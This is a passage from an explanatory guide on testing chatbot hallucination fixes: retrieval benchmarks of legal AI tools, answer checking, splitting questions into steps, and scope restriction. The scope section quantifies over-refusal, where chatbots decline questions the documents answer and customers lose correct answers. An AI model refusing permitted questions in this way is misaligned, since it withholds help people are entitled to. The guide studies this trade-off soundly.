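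| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source didn't apply, e.g. overruled | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |

LexisNexis apparently had more to gain from a better search than Westlaw, whose tool often found useful cases and then misread them. In one answer, it reported the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided in *Robers v. United States*. Its answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make a mistake.

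Magesh and colleagues made their 202 questions hard on purpose, and they don't present their rates as an estimate of how often lawyers get a hallucinated answer. They wanted to know whether retrieval had solved the problem of hallucination, as the vendors' advertising suggested. Dozens of failures on a hard test were enough to show that it hadn't.

### The vendors' claims and the dispute over the products

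LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said in a podcast interview that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Whether either claim is true depends on what counts as a hallucination. LexisNexis explained that "linked" meant users could click through to the source. LawNext, the legal technology site that conducted the interview, later printed the executive's full remark, which was mainly about made-up cases and statutes.

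An answer can link to a real source and still be false. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it named a real case that another judge had decided. A buyer who sees a claim like "hallucination-free" should ask which errors the vendor counted.

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches how-to guides and articles instead of the full body of court decisions. Critics called this an unfair comparison with Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters said that legal research of this kind was "not its intended use". Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that the company had refused three requests for access to the right product. One law firm's knowledge officer asked Westlaw's tool a question from the study about why Justice Ginsburg had dissented in the Supreme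 Court's same-sex marriage case. The tool's answer correctly stated that she had not dissented, whereas Ask Practical Law AI had answered as if she had.

Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to Westlaw's tool. On all 202 questions, it was accurate more than twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, so the critics were right that the first version of the study had underrated the company. But Westlaw's tool also hallucinated nearly twice as often. Its correct answer to one question had not shown how it would do on the other 201. *AI on Trial*, Stanford HAI's summary of the study, added the result on May 30.

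LexisNexis also objected, saying it had released an improved version in late April 2024, after most or all of the tests of Lexis+ AI. That may well be true, but an outside test can only cover the version on sale at the time.

### Legal tools in 2025 and 2026

*VLAIR*, a report by the benchmarking company Vals AI, compared three newer legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT in July 2025. Law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers, and lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing who had produced them. The legal tools scored 78 to 81 percent for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80 percent. All four scored higher than a group of lawyers who worked without generative AI.

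ChatGPT could search the web, so this test compared two kinds of retrieval. Searching a specialised legal collection made no visible difference to accuracy, but the legal tools scored 6 points higher on average for the quality of their sources. ChatGPT had better sources only where a question needed the latest information.

Accuracy figures of 65 percent in 2024 and 80 percent in 2025 do not show that legal tools improved, because the questions, products and scoring were all different. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were missing. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, which may have kept weak results out, and at least one participant was a customer of Vals AI.

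The two market leaders appear in a later test, though with a different task. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, used 1,647 yes-or-no questions on unemployment insurance law in the US states. They tested the Westlaw and Lexis+ tools for surveying many states at once, as well as STARA, a research tool that some of them had helped to build:

| | Accuracy | Share of true "yes" answers found |
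|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 50% | 100% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% |
| Standard retrieval system | 66% | 81% |
| STARA | 83% | 87% |

Westlaw AI gave too many "yes" answers, often because it had found a law on a related subject, and Lexis+ AI missed most of the laws it should have found. STARA attaches definitions, cross-references and the parent section to each passage before the model processes it, which addresses the splitting problem described above. That may explain part of its lead, but the researchers didn't test STARA without this step.

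The reference answers came from a survey that government lawyers had spent months compiling, but the survey had many gaps. Of the 181 cases in which STARA seemed to have wrongly answered "yes", it was right in 135. Correcting the reference answers for these cases raised its accuracy to 92 percent. The researchers did not make the same full correction for the commercial tools, so this figure isn't comparable with their 58 and 64 percent. A partial check suggests that Westlaw AI would have gained little, because only 5 of its 47 apparent errors turned out to be correct answers.

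The way the researchers asked their questions also affected the answers. Westlaw AI accepted only 300 characters, so they had to cut most of the background from their questions. Lexis+ AI changed 12 of 24 answers when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all 50, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66 to 83 percent.

In August 2026, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli reported in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* on eight systems whose components they could examine. Each system combined one of two search methods, by keyword or by meaning, with one of four language models, none of them current. The questions were about the European Union's data protection law, in English, and a national civil code, in French. The share of answers with at least one unsupported or contradicted claim ranged from 8 to 48 percent.

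Neither search method was better for every model. On the civil code, searching by meaning instead of keywords cut this share from 46 to 32 percent with the small model Llama 3.1 8B, but raised it from 8 to 22 percent with GPT-5. A developer who chose a search method by testing it with Llama and then upgraded to GPT-5 could end up with the method that works worse for the new model. Small error rates also add up in long answers. With keyword search, GPT-5 made about 18 claims per answer on data protection, and only 1.5 percent of them lacked support, yet a fifth of its answers contained at least one unsupported claim.

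### LinkedIn's support agent

In *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) describe a test much closer to the shop's situation. They compared four versions of LinkedIn's customer support chatbot on 100 past support conversations, running each several times. The simplest version searched once and answered. Two others were agents, meaning the model chose when to search and what to search for. The full support agent added constraints that made it build its answers from the retrieved help articles instead of from what the model learned in training.

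| | Answers with unsupported claims | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Single search | 5.3% | 78.7% |
| Search agent (ReAct design) | 4.8% | 79.0% |
| Search agent (OpenAI tools) | 6.2% | 75.0% |
| Full support agent | under 0.1% | 87.8% |

Letting the model control the search made little difference. The full agent almost eliminated unsupported claims, and evidently not by saying less, since its answers were also more complete. But all four versions used retrieval, so the test can't show how much retrieval itself contributed.

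The figure of under 0.1 percent is based on GPT-4.1's judgments of whether answers were grounded in the retrieved articles, not whether they were true. In a separate check on 100 chats, these judgments matched human ones 87 percent of the time. LinkedIn also uses GPT-4.1's scores to select the agent's prompts, so the agent may have become particularly good at getting high scores from GPT-4.1. And 100 conversations are too few to establish such a low rate. Even if they were independent and contained no errors, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 percent.

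The drop from about 5 percent is still probably real, because the constraints target exactly the fault the judge measured. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that when no article contains the answer, the agent can avoid making one up but can't give a correct one.

### When the passages don't contain the answer

A retrieved passage can be about the right subject without answering the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of someone asking which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining what a 404 error means is relevant but doesn't name the laboratory.

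*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a study by Google and university researchers, defines passages as sufficient if they contain enough information for a plausible, definite answer. The answer doesn't have to be true, so last year's refund page would count as sufficient. The definition is practical because a model can judge sufficiency without a reference answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93 percent of 115 examples.

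The researchers then gave several models questions from three public datasets, with and without passages. Accuracy generally improved with retrieval, but the models declined less often:

| Share of questions declined | Without passages | With passages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Fewer refusals are welcome when the passages contain the answer, but the models often guessed when it was missing. According to Rashtchian and Juan, Google's small model Gemma answered 10.2 percent of questions wrongly when given no passages and 66.1 percent when given insufficient ones. Questions for which a search finds too little are probably harder than average, which may explain some of the rise but hardly all of it. Joren and colleagues suggest that any text on the subject makes a model more confident.

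Declining whenever the passages were insufficient would have discarded many good answers in this test, because the larger models were right on 35 to 62 percent of such questions. Some were yes-or-no questions, and in other cases the passage supplied the one fact the model lacked. The researchers did better by combining the sufficiency check with the model's own estimate of its confidence, which raised by 2 to 10 percent the share of given answers that were correct. The shop could be stricter, because a model has no general knowledge of the shop's refund rules.

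Later work confirms that models guess, but also shows that their behavior depends heavily on how developers set them up. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), many models made up plausible details when the evidence was incomplete, while some declined questions that the passages did answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) asked retrieval products questions that their documents couldn't answer. The products answered anyway between 0 and 98 percent of the time, depending on the product's policy.

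A system can also search again when its first search misses something. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product in which one model checks the retrieved passages and a draft answer, identifies what is missing and sends the system back to look for it. The product answered 90.1 percent of 824 multi-step questions correctly, and Google reports accuracy up to 34 percent higher than with standard retrieval. Google ran this test on its own product. The product also plans and splits up the questions, so the checking step may account for only part of the gain.

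### When retrieval helps, does nothing or harms

Retrieval helps most when the model can't answer from its training alone. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested this with documents about an invented world called Aventuria. Without the documents, two models scored close to the minimum, and the larger was no better than the smaller. Every version with retrieval scored far higher. A shop's return policy is a similar case, because a model can't work it out from its training.

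At the other extreme, *MuninAI* (2026), a paper on a research assistant, found that three different models were less accurate when given the top five abstracts from a search than when given none. When the abstracts lacked the requested value, the model responded as if it couldn't answer, although it could sometimes have supplied the value from its training. It gave no final answer to 162 of 199 questions. The few answers it did give were slightly more reliable, so the error rate per answer would not have shown the loss of accuracy.

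A rough calculation shows how good a search has to be. Suppose a chatbot is right 92 percent of the time with sufficient passages, 10 percent with insufficient ones and 20 percent with none. If the search finds sufficient passages for a share *r* of the questions, retrieval increases the number of correct answers when:

r × 92% + (1 − r) × 10% > 20%

This is true once *r* exceeds 12 percent, so even a bad search helps. Now suppose the questions are about general knowledge, and the model is right 85 percent of the time with no passages and 50 percent with insufficient ones. The search then has to succeed on more than 83 percent of the questions for retrieval to reduce errors. Near 83 percent, retrieval makes little or no difference to the total number of errors, although it may be correcting some answers and spoiling others.

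The calculation treats a refusal and a wrong answer alike, so the shop should also compare the number of wrong answers, separately for each topic. Retrieval may be essential for questions about refunds but useless, or even harmful, for questions about how Bluetooth works. In that case the router can send refund questions to the search and let the model answer Bluetooth questions by itself.

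## Testing whether splitting the work into steps reduces errors

Decomposition, or splitting the work into smaller steps, covers several quite different designs.

One design splits a question into sub-questions, searches for each one and combines the results. If a customer asks, "Do I have longer to return headphones or a television, and who pays the postage?", a single search may find only the headphones page. The chatbot can instead write a sub-question about each product and each rule. Some sub-questions depend on the answers to others. For "Can I return the headphones that came with my phone?", the chatbot has to find out which headphones those were before it can look for the rule.

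Another design splits the work into stages. Suppose a customer writes: "My in-ear headphones stopped working after three weeks. What can I do?" The first prompt has a model identify the product, the fault and the date, the second has it decide whether the refund policy or the warranty applies, and the third has it write the reply. Developers often call the stages agents if each is a model with its own role. A router, which sorts questions, is a simple stage of this kind. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, also sorts questions before answering them.

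A chatbot can also draft an answer and check it before the customer sees it. Suppose a customer asks, "How do I return my headphones?" and the chatbot drafts a reply with a 30-day limit. It then splits the draft into claims, much as graders do, and turns each claim into a question, such as "How many days do customers have to return headphones?" It finds 14 days on the refund page and corrects the draft.

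### How errors add up

Suppose a chatbot works in four steps, each of which is right 97 percent of the time when the earlier steps are right. If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the answer, the share of correct answers is:

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 88.5%

A single prompt that is right 92 percent of the time would be more accurate than this chain, even though each step in the chain is right more often than the prompt. For the chain to be right 97 percent of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.2 percent of the time.

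In practice, errors in different steps are seldom independent. The chain would still be right 97 percent of the time if all four steps failed on the same difficult questions, but only 88 percent of the time if no two steps ever failed on the same question.

A later step can sometimes correct an earlier mistake, but only if it has the necessary information. If the first step records "headphones" instead of "in-ear headphones" and passes on only its summary, the step that writes the reply lacks the detail that makes the exception apply. Tran and Kiela (2026) make a general version of this argument in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. A message written from a text can't contain more information about the right answer than the text itself, so a model that used the full text perfectly would do at least as well as one that had only the message. Real models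 don't use long texts perfectly, so a good summary can still help. The shop can limit the loss of information by giving every step the customer's original message.

### What a checking step does

Now suppose the shop's chatbot gives wrong answers to 10 percent of questions, and the developers add a checker that blocks suspect answers. It catches 60 percent of the wrong answers and wrongly blocks 5 percent of the good ones. The table shows the result for 1,000 questions, and for a better chatbot that starts with only 2 percent wrong:

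| | 10% wrong before | 2% wrong before |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers blocked | 60 | 12 |
| Good answers blocked | 45 | 49 |
| Questions answered wrongly | 40 (4%) | 8 (0.8%) |
| Questions answered correctly | 855 (85.5%) | 931 (93.1%) |
| Questions unanswered | 105 (10.5%) | 61 (6.1%) |

The checker cuts the error rate by more than half with both chatbots. It blocks fewer good answers than wrong ones with the weaker chatbot, but four good answers for every wrong one with the better chatbot.

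The checker could send suspect answers back for rewriting instead of blocking them. Suppose rewriting corrects 40 of the 60 wrong answers that the checker flagged with the weaker chatbot, but spoils 9 of the 45 correct answers it also flagged. Then 93.1 percent of the questions get a correct answer and 6.9 percent get a wrong one. More customers get a correct answer than with blocking, but more also get a wrong one.

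### Chain-of-verification

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known version of this method. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that test its claims, answers those questions and then revises the draft. It has no documents to consult, so it can check its claims only against what it learned in training.

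"Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models" tested its method on Llama 65B, an early model from Meta. On requests for lists, such as politicians born in Boston, the method reduced the average number of wrong names per answer from 2.95 to 0.68, but it also reduced the number of right names from 0.59 to 0.38. It therefore removed about three-quarters of the wrong names and a third of the right ones. In biographies, the share of facts that an automatic checker could confirm rose from 55.9 to 71.4 percent, while the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. Each biography had roughly 9.3 confirmed facts before and 8.8 after, so most of the lost facts were unconfirmed. On 418 questions with short answers, both precision and completeness improved, so the method does more than delete things.

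A model checking its draft tends to repeat the draft's mistakes if the draft is in the prompt. The biographies scored 60.8 percent when one prompt contained both the draft and the checks, and 63.7 percent when the model answered each check in a separate prompt without the draft. Adding a step that compared each answer with the draft raised the score to 71.4 percent, the best result. Open questions also worked better than yes-or-no ones when the model answered them separately, so the shop should word its checks as "How many days?" instead of "Is it 30 days?"

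Even a separate check won't catch an error that comes from an outdated page if it relies on the same page.

### Testing each stage and the whole chain

To test one stage, the shop gives it correct inputs and compares its outputs with reference outputs. For the stage that identifies the product, the shop needs only a list of customer messages and the right product for each.

Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, tested the answering steps by giving nine language models sub-questions that people had already checked, so a bad split could not cause a wrong answer. A chatbot that writes its own sub-questions could do worse.

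Stages that pass these tests can still fail together, because in use each one receives the imperfect output of the one before. The shop therefore also has to run the whole chain. To see how much a better version of one stage could help, it can correct that stage's output by hand and run the chain again. Supplying the correct passages does the same for the search.

Testers can measure how well the checker works by changing one fact in half of a set of correct answers, then counting how many changed and unchanged answers it blocks. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the test should also include wrong answers the chatbot has given.

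Saving each step's output helps to find which step caused an error. Tran and Kiela compared a single prompt with a chain of steps on the same questions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the chain failed on 124 questions that the single prompt answered correctly. In 23 of those cases, the right answer had appeared in one of the chain's steps but the last step left it out, so better reasoning in the earlier steps wouldn't have helped.

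### A control with equal effort

A chatbot that works in steps calls the language model several times for each question, so it may do better only because it uses more computing. A chatbot using a single prompt might improve just as much if it were given the same amount.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, checked nine published studies of systems with several agents. In 123 comparisons, such a system did better than a single attempt by one model, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared when the model working alone could make several attempts. One of the nine studies tested debates, in which five agents read each other's answers and revise their own. On average, a single attempt was right 67.0 percent of the time, a debate 71.5 percent, and a simple majority vote among five answers 74.7 percent. The vote also used less computing than the debate, because it counted the answers the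 agents gave before debating.

The figures from these studies show how misleading a single attempt can be as a control, but not how often splitting the work fails, because many of the systems used debate instead.

The two versions don't need to use exactly the same amount of computing. The control has to use at least as much as the split version for a test to show that splitting helps, and no more than the split version if the test is to show that it doesn't. If a single prompt does just as well with a quarter of the computing, the shop can stop testing.

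Suppose the split version processes 6,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question and the single prompt 1,500. The shop can bring the single prompt up to about 6,000 by letting it reason for longer or by having the model answer several times. Refund answers are free text, so the shop can't simply pick the most common one, but in a final call the model can read all the attempts and write one answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends this control for free text. Both versions should also retrieve the same number of passages, because a chatbot that searches four times may do better just by reading more pages.

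Tran and Kiela compared a single prompt with two ways of splitting the work, giving each the same limit on the total number of tokens used for reasoning. They tested four models on two sets of questions that require several facts. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single prompt was right 41.8 percent of the time on average, compared with 37.9 percent for a sequence of steps and 36.9 percent for sub-tasks handled in parallel. The single prompt led even though it often used less than its full allowance.

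The sequence of steps scored higher in two situations. With a cap of 100 tokens, it scored 36.4 percent against 29.0, though the models hardly reasoned under that limit. It also scored higher when the researchers replaced 70 percent of the text supplied to the model with random words. A shop's help pages are rarely that garbled, but splitting the work may be worth testing where the relevant rule is surrounded by a lot of misleading text.

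If splitting the work beats one quick attempt but not a control that uses the same effort without splitting, customers still get better answers than before. The shop can then choose whichever of the two methods is cheaper or faster.

### Splitting questions for the document search

There is a stronger case for splitting when the facts are on separate pages, because no amount of reasoning can supply a page that the search didn't find. Ammann, Golde and Akbik (2025), in *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested it together with re-ranking, in which a slower model picks the best passages. They used HotpotQA, a public benchmark whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. The scores measure how many words an answer shares with the reference, which is reasonable for answers of a few words:

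| | Without re-ranking | With re-ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Whole question | 31.3 | 32.9 |
| Split question | 32.3 | 35.0 |

Splitting added 1.0 point by itself and 2.1 points with re-ranking. Sub-questions bring in more of the right passages but also more useless ones, which the re-ranker can remove. All four versions gave the model ten passages, so the gain didn't come from reading more. The splitting was crude, because the model wrote the maximum of five sub-questions for 98.6 percent of the questions, although about two-thirds of the questions needed only two facts.

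Shaikh (2026), in *Dissecting Agentic RAG*, tested a system on 5,000 HotpotQA questions, switching off one part at a time. When the system didn't split questions into sub-questions, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 53.2 to 51.9 percent, a statistically significant but small difference. It also took 2.5 seconds per question instead of 5.6. Because the system searched once for each sub-question, switching off splitting also reduced the number of searches to one, so we can't tell how much of the drop in accuracy came from each change.

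Shaikh attributes most of the system's advantage over a simple one to repeated searching, because the score fell to 46.1 percent when the system could search only once. But in that test the system still split the question and searched only for the first part. A single search for the whole question scored 51.9 percent, so much of the drop probably came from searching for only part of the question.

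A bad split can do far more damage. In *Faithful in Steps*, Liu, Ru and colleagues (2026) tested systems that answer questions using pictures and text. On one dataset, ordinary retrieval scored 42.5 percent, while a system with a ready-made question splitter scored 10.4 percent. On a similar dataset, the same splitter raised the score from 10.4 to 13.1 percent. The researchers then trained their own splitter by rewarding sub-questions that led the search to the right documents, and it scored 46.0 percent on the first dataset. Re-ranking without any splitting reached 44.5 percent, so splitting may account for less than half of the gain over ordinary retrieval. The shop can't assume that a splitter will work on its questions because it worked on someone else's.

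Splitting can also produce fuller answers with weaker support. In Cochran's *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 answered 13 questions about 24 research papers. Two judge models scored how well it connected papers on the four questions that required this, and splitting raised the average score from 3.25 to 9.5 out of 10. But across all 13 questions, the share of cited claims that the cited passages fully supported fell from 53.8 to 32.4 percent. Support also fell on the questions needing several papers, where Cochran had predicted it would improve.

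Both results are uncertain. The split version used 6.3 times as many tokens and wrote longer answers, which may have impressed the judges. The model that checked the citations was stricter than people, and nobody checked its verdicts on the split version. Still, the shop should measure completeness and groundedness separately when it tests a splitter. One possible reason for such losses, according to *Query Decomposition for RAG* (2025), is that searching for each sub-question gives the model more text to read, and longer inputs can make its answers worse.

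### Five designs for a consumer-law chatbot

In *HalluDetect*, Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues (2025) built and compared five versions of a chatbot for consumer complaints in India, all with retrieval and the small model Llama 3.1 8B. One was plain, and another had stricter instructions to stay within the documents. Two more added a check to the stricter version, either an editor that revised the draft or a checker that examined it claim by claim. The last divided the work among the roles of receptionist, paralegal, lawyer and drafter.

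Each version held 30 conversations with a simulated user, a language model playing the customer. An automatic detector, also called HalluDetect, then counted serious errors:

| Design | Model calls per reply | Errors flagged per turn | Conversations with a flagged error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | 0.82 | 18 of 30 |
| Stricter instructions | 2 | 0.77 | 19 of 30 |
| Editor | 3 | 0.45 | 17 of 30 |
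| Claim checker | 4 | 0.59 | 15 of 30 |
| Separate roles | 3 | 0.42 | 14 of 30 |

The chatbot with separate roles did best, with about half as many flagged errors per turn as the plain version. The number of conversations with an error fell much less, from 18 to 14. Even if that drop came from four conversations improving and none getting worse, the p-value would be 0.125. The researchers tested whether their detector was significantly better than other detectors, but did not test whether the differences between the chatbots were significant.

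The detector also adds uncertainty. When people checked its work on 115 earlier conversations, only about 55 percent of the errors it flagged were real. All of those conversations came from the plain chatbot, so nobody knows whether it was equally accurate on the other four chatbots.

The prompts may explain some of the differences. The claim checker labels each claim true, false or unverifiable, and the next prompt tells the model to correct the false claims and leave the unverifiable ones unchanged. The detector flags claims that the documents don't support, such as an invented phone number, and the editor's prompt tells the model to remove them. This may be why the editor did better with fewer calls. A shop that adds a claim checker has to decide what to do with claims the checker can't confirm.

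In the version with separate roles, when a customer has given few details, the receptionist sends them to the paralegal, whose instructions are to ask questions and give no legal advice. A turn that only asks a question contains little that can be wrong, so some of the improvement may come from giving less advice per turn. The study didn't measure whether customers ended up with complete answers.

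The test also had no equal-effort control. The obvious one would give the version with stricter instructions one or two more calls to answer again and choose the better reply. Until someone runs that comparison, the study is reasonable evidence that an editing step or separate roles can help a small model, but not that they help because they split the work.

### Whether stronger models still need it

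Current models reason through several steps before they answer, so they already do some of the splitting. Results from Madhwal and colleagues suggest that this has reduced the benefit of splitting questions for them. The researchers asked models 1,433 questions that each required several facts, without giving them any documents. On one of the six question sets, giving Qwen2.5 72B the correct sub-questions raised its accuracy from 31.7 to 58.5 percent. GPT-5.1, a stronger model from late 2025, received all the sub-questions at once, and its accuracy changed by between −1.2 and +3.2 points across the six sets. When it received them one at a time, without the original question, its accuracy fell on five of the six sets, by up to 7.8 points.

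Tran and Kiela also compared several generations of Gemini. Newer models did better with both a single prompt and a sequence of steps, but the sequence never consistently outperformed the single prompt. Neither study includes the strongest models of late 2026, which probably need even less help with reasoning.

Stronger models have made explicit splitting less useful for working through facts the model already has. The evidence is less clear for searching separate documents, where Cochran's results suggest that splitting can still change a strong model's answers. But a current model can often search again without being told to, as in LinkedIn's support agent. Steps that helped an old model may only slow down a new one, so the shop should rerun the comparison with splitting switched off each time it upgrades its model.

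Splitting may still be useful for finding doubtful answers. Madhwal and colleagues had models answer each question both directly and through sub-questions, and decline if the two answers disagreed. On five of the six question sets, this method detected GPT-5.1's errors better than asking the model whether it was sure, as scored by a measure that counts both missed errors and needless refusals. The method used an average of 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct answer, and it can't detect an error when the model gives the same wrong answer both ways.

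## Testing whether restricting the scope reduces errors

Scope restriction makes a chatbot decline questions outside a defined set of topics. It nearly always reduces the number of wrong answers, because the chatbot can't answer a question wrongly if it declines it. Testers also need to count the questions that the chatbot used to answer correctly and now declines, and to check whether its answers to the questions it still accepts have improved.

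### Ways to restrict the scope

The easiest way to restrict a chatbot's scope is to add a line to the system prompt, such as "Answer only questions about our products, orders and policies." The language model then has to classify each message as in or out of scope.

Developers can also put a classifier in front of the language model. The classifier is a small program, trained on examples of acceptable and unacceptable messages, that estimates how likely a new message is to be acceptable. If the estimate is too low, the message never reaches the model.

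A similarity threshold uses the scores by which the document search ranks passages. The chatbot declines whenever the best match scores below, say, 0.6.

All three methods can let through a question that the chatbot should decline, or block one that it should answer:

| Method | Wrongly answered | Wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | "Write my school essay on how headphones work", because it mentions a product | "Can I wear these while cycling?", because the prompt doesn't mention safety |
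| Classifier | "Write to my landlord about my missing parcel", because it looks like a delivery question | "buds dead, money back?", because the training examples were full sentences |
| Similarity threshold | "Can I get a refund on concert tickets?", because it closely matches the refund page | "Do you take them back?", because it doesn't closely match any page |

Many chatbots decline with a fixed fallback reply, such as "I can only help with questions about our shop. Our staff can help with anything else." A fixed reply prevents the model from improvising a refusal that contains half an answer, such as "I can't advise on concert tickets, but most venues refund them within 14 days." It also makes refusals easy to count. However, it doesn't affect which questions the chatbot declines, so it can't make up for a bad classifier. And a customer who asks about a refund and the football results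 in one message may get no answer to either.

A question can also be on topic but have no answer in the documents. If a customer asks whether the shop engraves headphones, a classifier should let the question through. The chatbot then has to detect that none of the passages mentions engraving. Testers should therefore report results separately for questions with answers in the documents, on-topic questions without answers there, and off-topic questions.

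### When refusals account for the whole improvement

Suppose the shop's chatbot answers all 200 test questions and gets 30 wrong. The developers add a line restricting its scope. The new version declines 40 questions and gets 16 of the other 160 wrong, so the error rate per answer falls from 15 to 10 percent.

To see where the improvement came from, testers can pair the two versions' results question by question, as with any other mitigation, but with an extra column for refusals:

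| | New version right | New version wrong | New version declined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 141 | 5 | 24 | 170 |
| Old version wrong | 3 | 11 | 16 | 30 |
| Total | 144 | 16 | 40 | 200 |

On the 160 questions that the new version answered, the old version made 14 errors (3 + 11), two fewer than the new one. The whole improvement therefore came from declining questions. This prevented 16 wrong answers but also kept customers from getting 24 correct ones.

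The same error rates could also result from better answers. If the old version had made 24 of its 30 errors on those 160 questions, the new version would have cut the errors on them from 24 to 16. Readers can't tell which case occurred if a report gives only the fall from 15 to 10 percent.

Even if the whole improvement comes from declining questions, the restriction may be worth keeping. The old version got 40 percent of the declined questions wrong, compared with 15 percent of all questions, so the new version was declining the riskier ones. Declining 40 questions at random would have prevented about six errors and lost about 34 correct answers.

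The shop may not mind losing the 24 answers if most were about how Bluetooth works. But if most were about refunds, customers will have to phone the shop for answers that its chatbot used to give correctly.

A low answer rate looks reasonable when many of the test questions are off-topic, but refusing a question that the documents answer is a mistake. An answer rate of 80 percent is therefore hard to interpret unless testers also report how many of the questions the chatbot should have answered.

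### The curve of error rate against answer rate

With a classifier or a similarity threshold, the developers can choose how cautious the chatbot is. Each setting gives one answer rate and one error rate per answer, and plotting the two against each other for every setting gives a curve. Here are invented results for the shop's old version with various similarity thresholds:

| Minimum similarity | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Answer rate | Error rate per answer |
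|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 30 | 100% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 180 | 25 | 90% | 13.9% |
| 0.6 | 160 | 20 | 80% | 12.5% |
| 0.7 | 130 | 13 | 65% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 8 | 50% | 8% |

Real curves lie between two extremes. At one, similarity is unrelated to correctness, and the error rate per answer stays at about 15 percent whatever the threshold. At the other, similarity separates right from wrong answers perfectly, so the chatbot can decline the 30 questions it would get wrong and answer the remaining 85 percent correctly.

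The curve also lets us compare methods at the same answer rate. When both answer 80 percent of questions, the version with the new line in its prompt has an error rate of 10 percent and the similarity threshold has one of 12.5 percent, so the new line is better. Someone who compared the new line only with the strictest threshold, which has an error rate of 8 percent, might choose the threshold without noticing that it declines half of all questions.

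As the threshold rises, preventing each additional wrong answer usually means withholding more correct ones. Introducing a threshold of 0.5 prevents five wrong answers and loses 15 correct ones. Raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 also prevents five wrong answers, but loses 25 correct ones.

The best setting depends on what each outcome costs. Suppose a refusal leads to a phone call that costs the shop 5 dollars, and a wrong answer costs 40 dollars on average. Declining a group of questions then saves money if more than 5/40, or 12.5 percent, of the answers would have been wrong. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 declines 30 more questions, of which five, or 17 percent, would have had wrong answers, so even the strictest setting is worthwhile. If a wrong answer cost only 20 dollars, the break-even error rate would be 25 percent, and none of these thresholds would save the shop any money.

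A curve based on 200 questions is rough, and picking the best-looking point on it is a form of tuning, so testers should choose the threshold on the development questions and measure its effect on the held-out ones. They also have to repeat this when the shop changes its search model, because a similarity of 0.6 may mean something quite different with a different model.

### Off-topic questions in 21 roles

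In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models stay within a scope that developers set in the system prompt. They wrote system prompts for 21 roles, including a bank helper and a medical appointment scheduler. Each prompt described the role, listed what the chatbot should and should not do, and gave a fallback reply and examples of good answers and refusals.

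For each role, ChatGPT wrote 50 questions that the chatbot should accept, and the researchers kept only those that three people all judged to be within the role. The off-topic questions were 3,351 exam questions from MMLU, a public benchmark of general knowledge. For each role, the researchers also used versions of these questions that another model had disguised to look like part of the chatbot's job. They tested 20 models that anyone can download, in English, Chinese and Hindi, and six commercial models in English.

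The main result is a score that combines two rates. The acceptance rate is the share of in-scope questions that the chatbot accepts. The refusal rate is the share of off-topic questions it declines, averaged over the plain and disguised versions. The score is the harmonic mean of the two:

score = 2 × acceptance rate × refusal rate / (acceptance rate + refusal rate)

OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B accepted 99.32 percent of the in-scope questions in English and declined 58.12 percent of the off-topic ones:

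2 × 99.32 × 58.12 / (99.32 + 58.12) = 73.33

The ordinary average of the two rates would be 78.72. The harmonic mean is lower because it gives more weight to the smaller rate. A chatbot that accepted everything, or declined everything, would have a harmonic mean of zero, compared with an ordinary average of 50.

Here are the English results for seven of the models. The refusal rates in the table are for plain off-topic questions, while the scores also include the disguised ones:

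| | In-scope questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81% | 95.14% | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76% | 99.90% | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05% | 98.38% | 89.04 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.14% | 99.91% | 79.96 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.76% | 97.62% | 77.07 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.32% | 80.42% | 73.33 |
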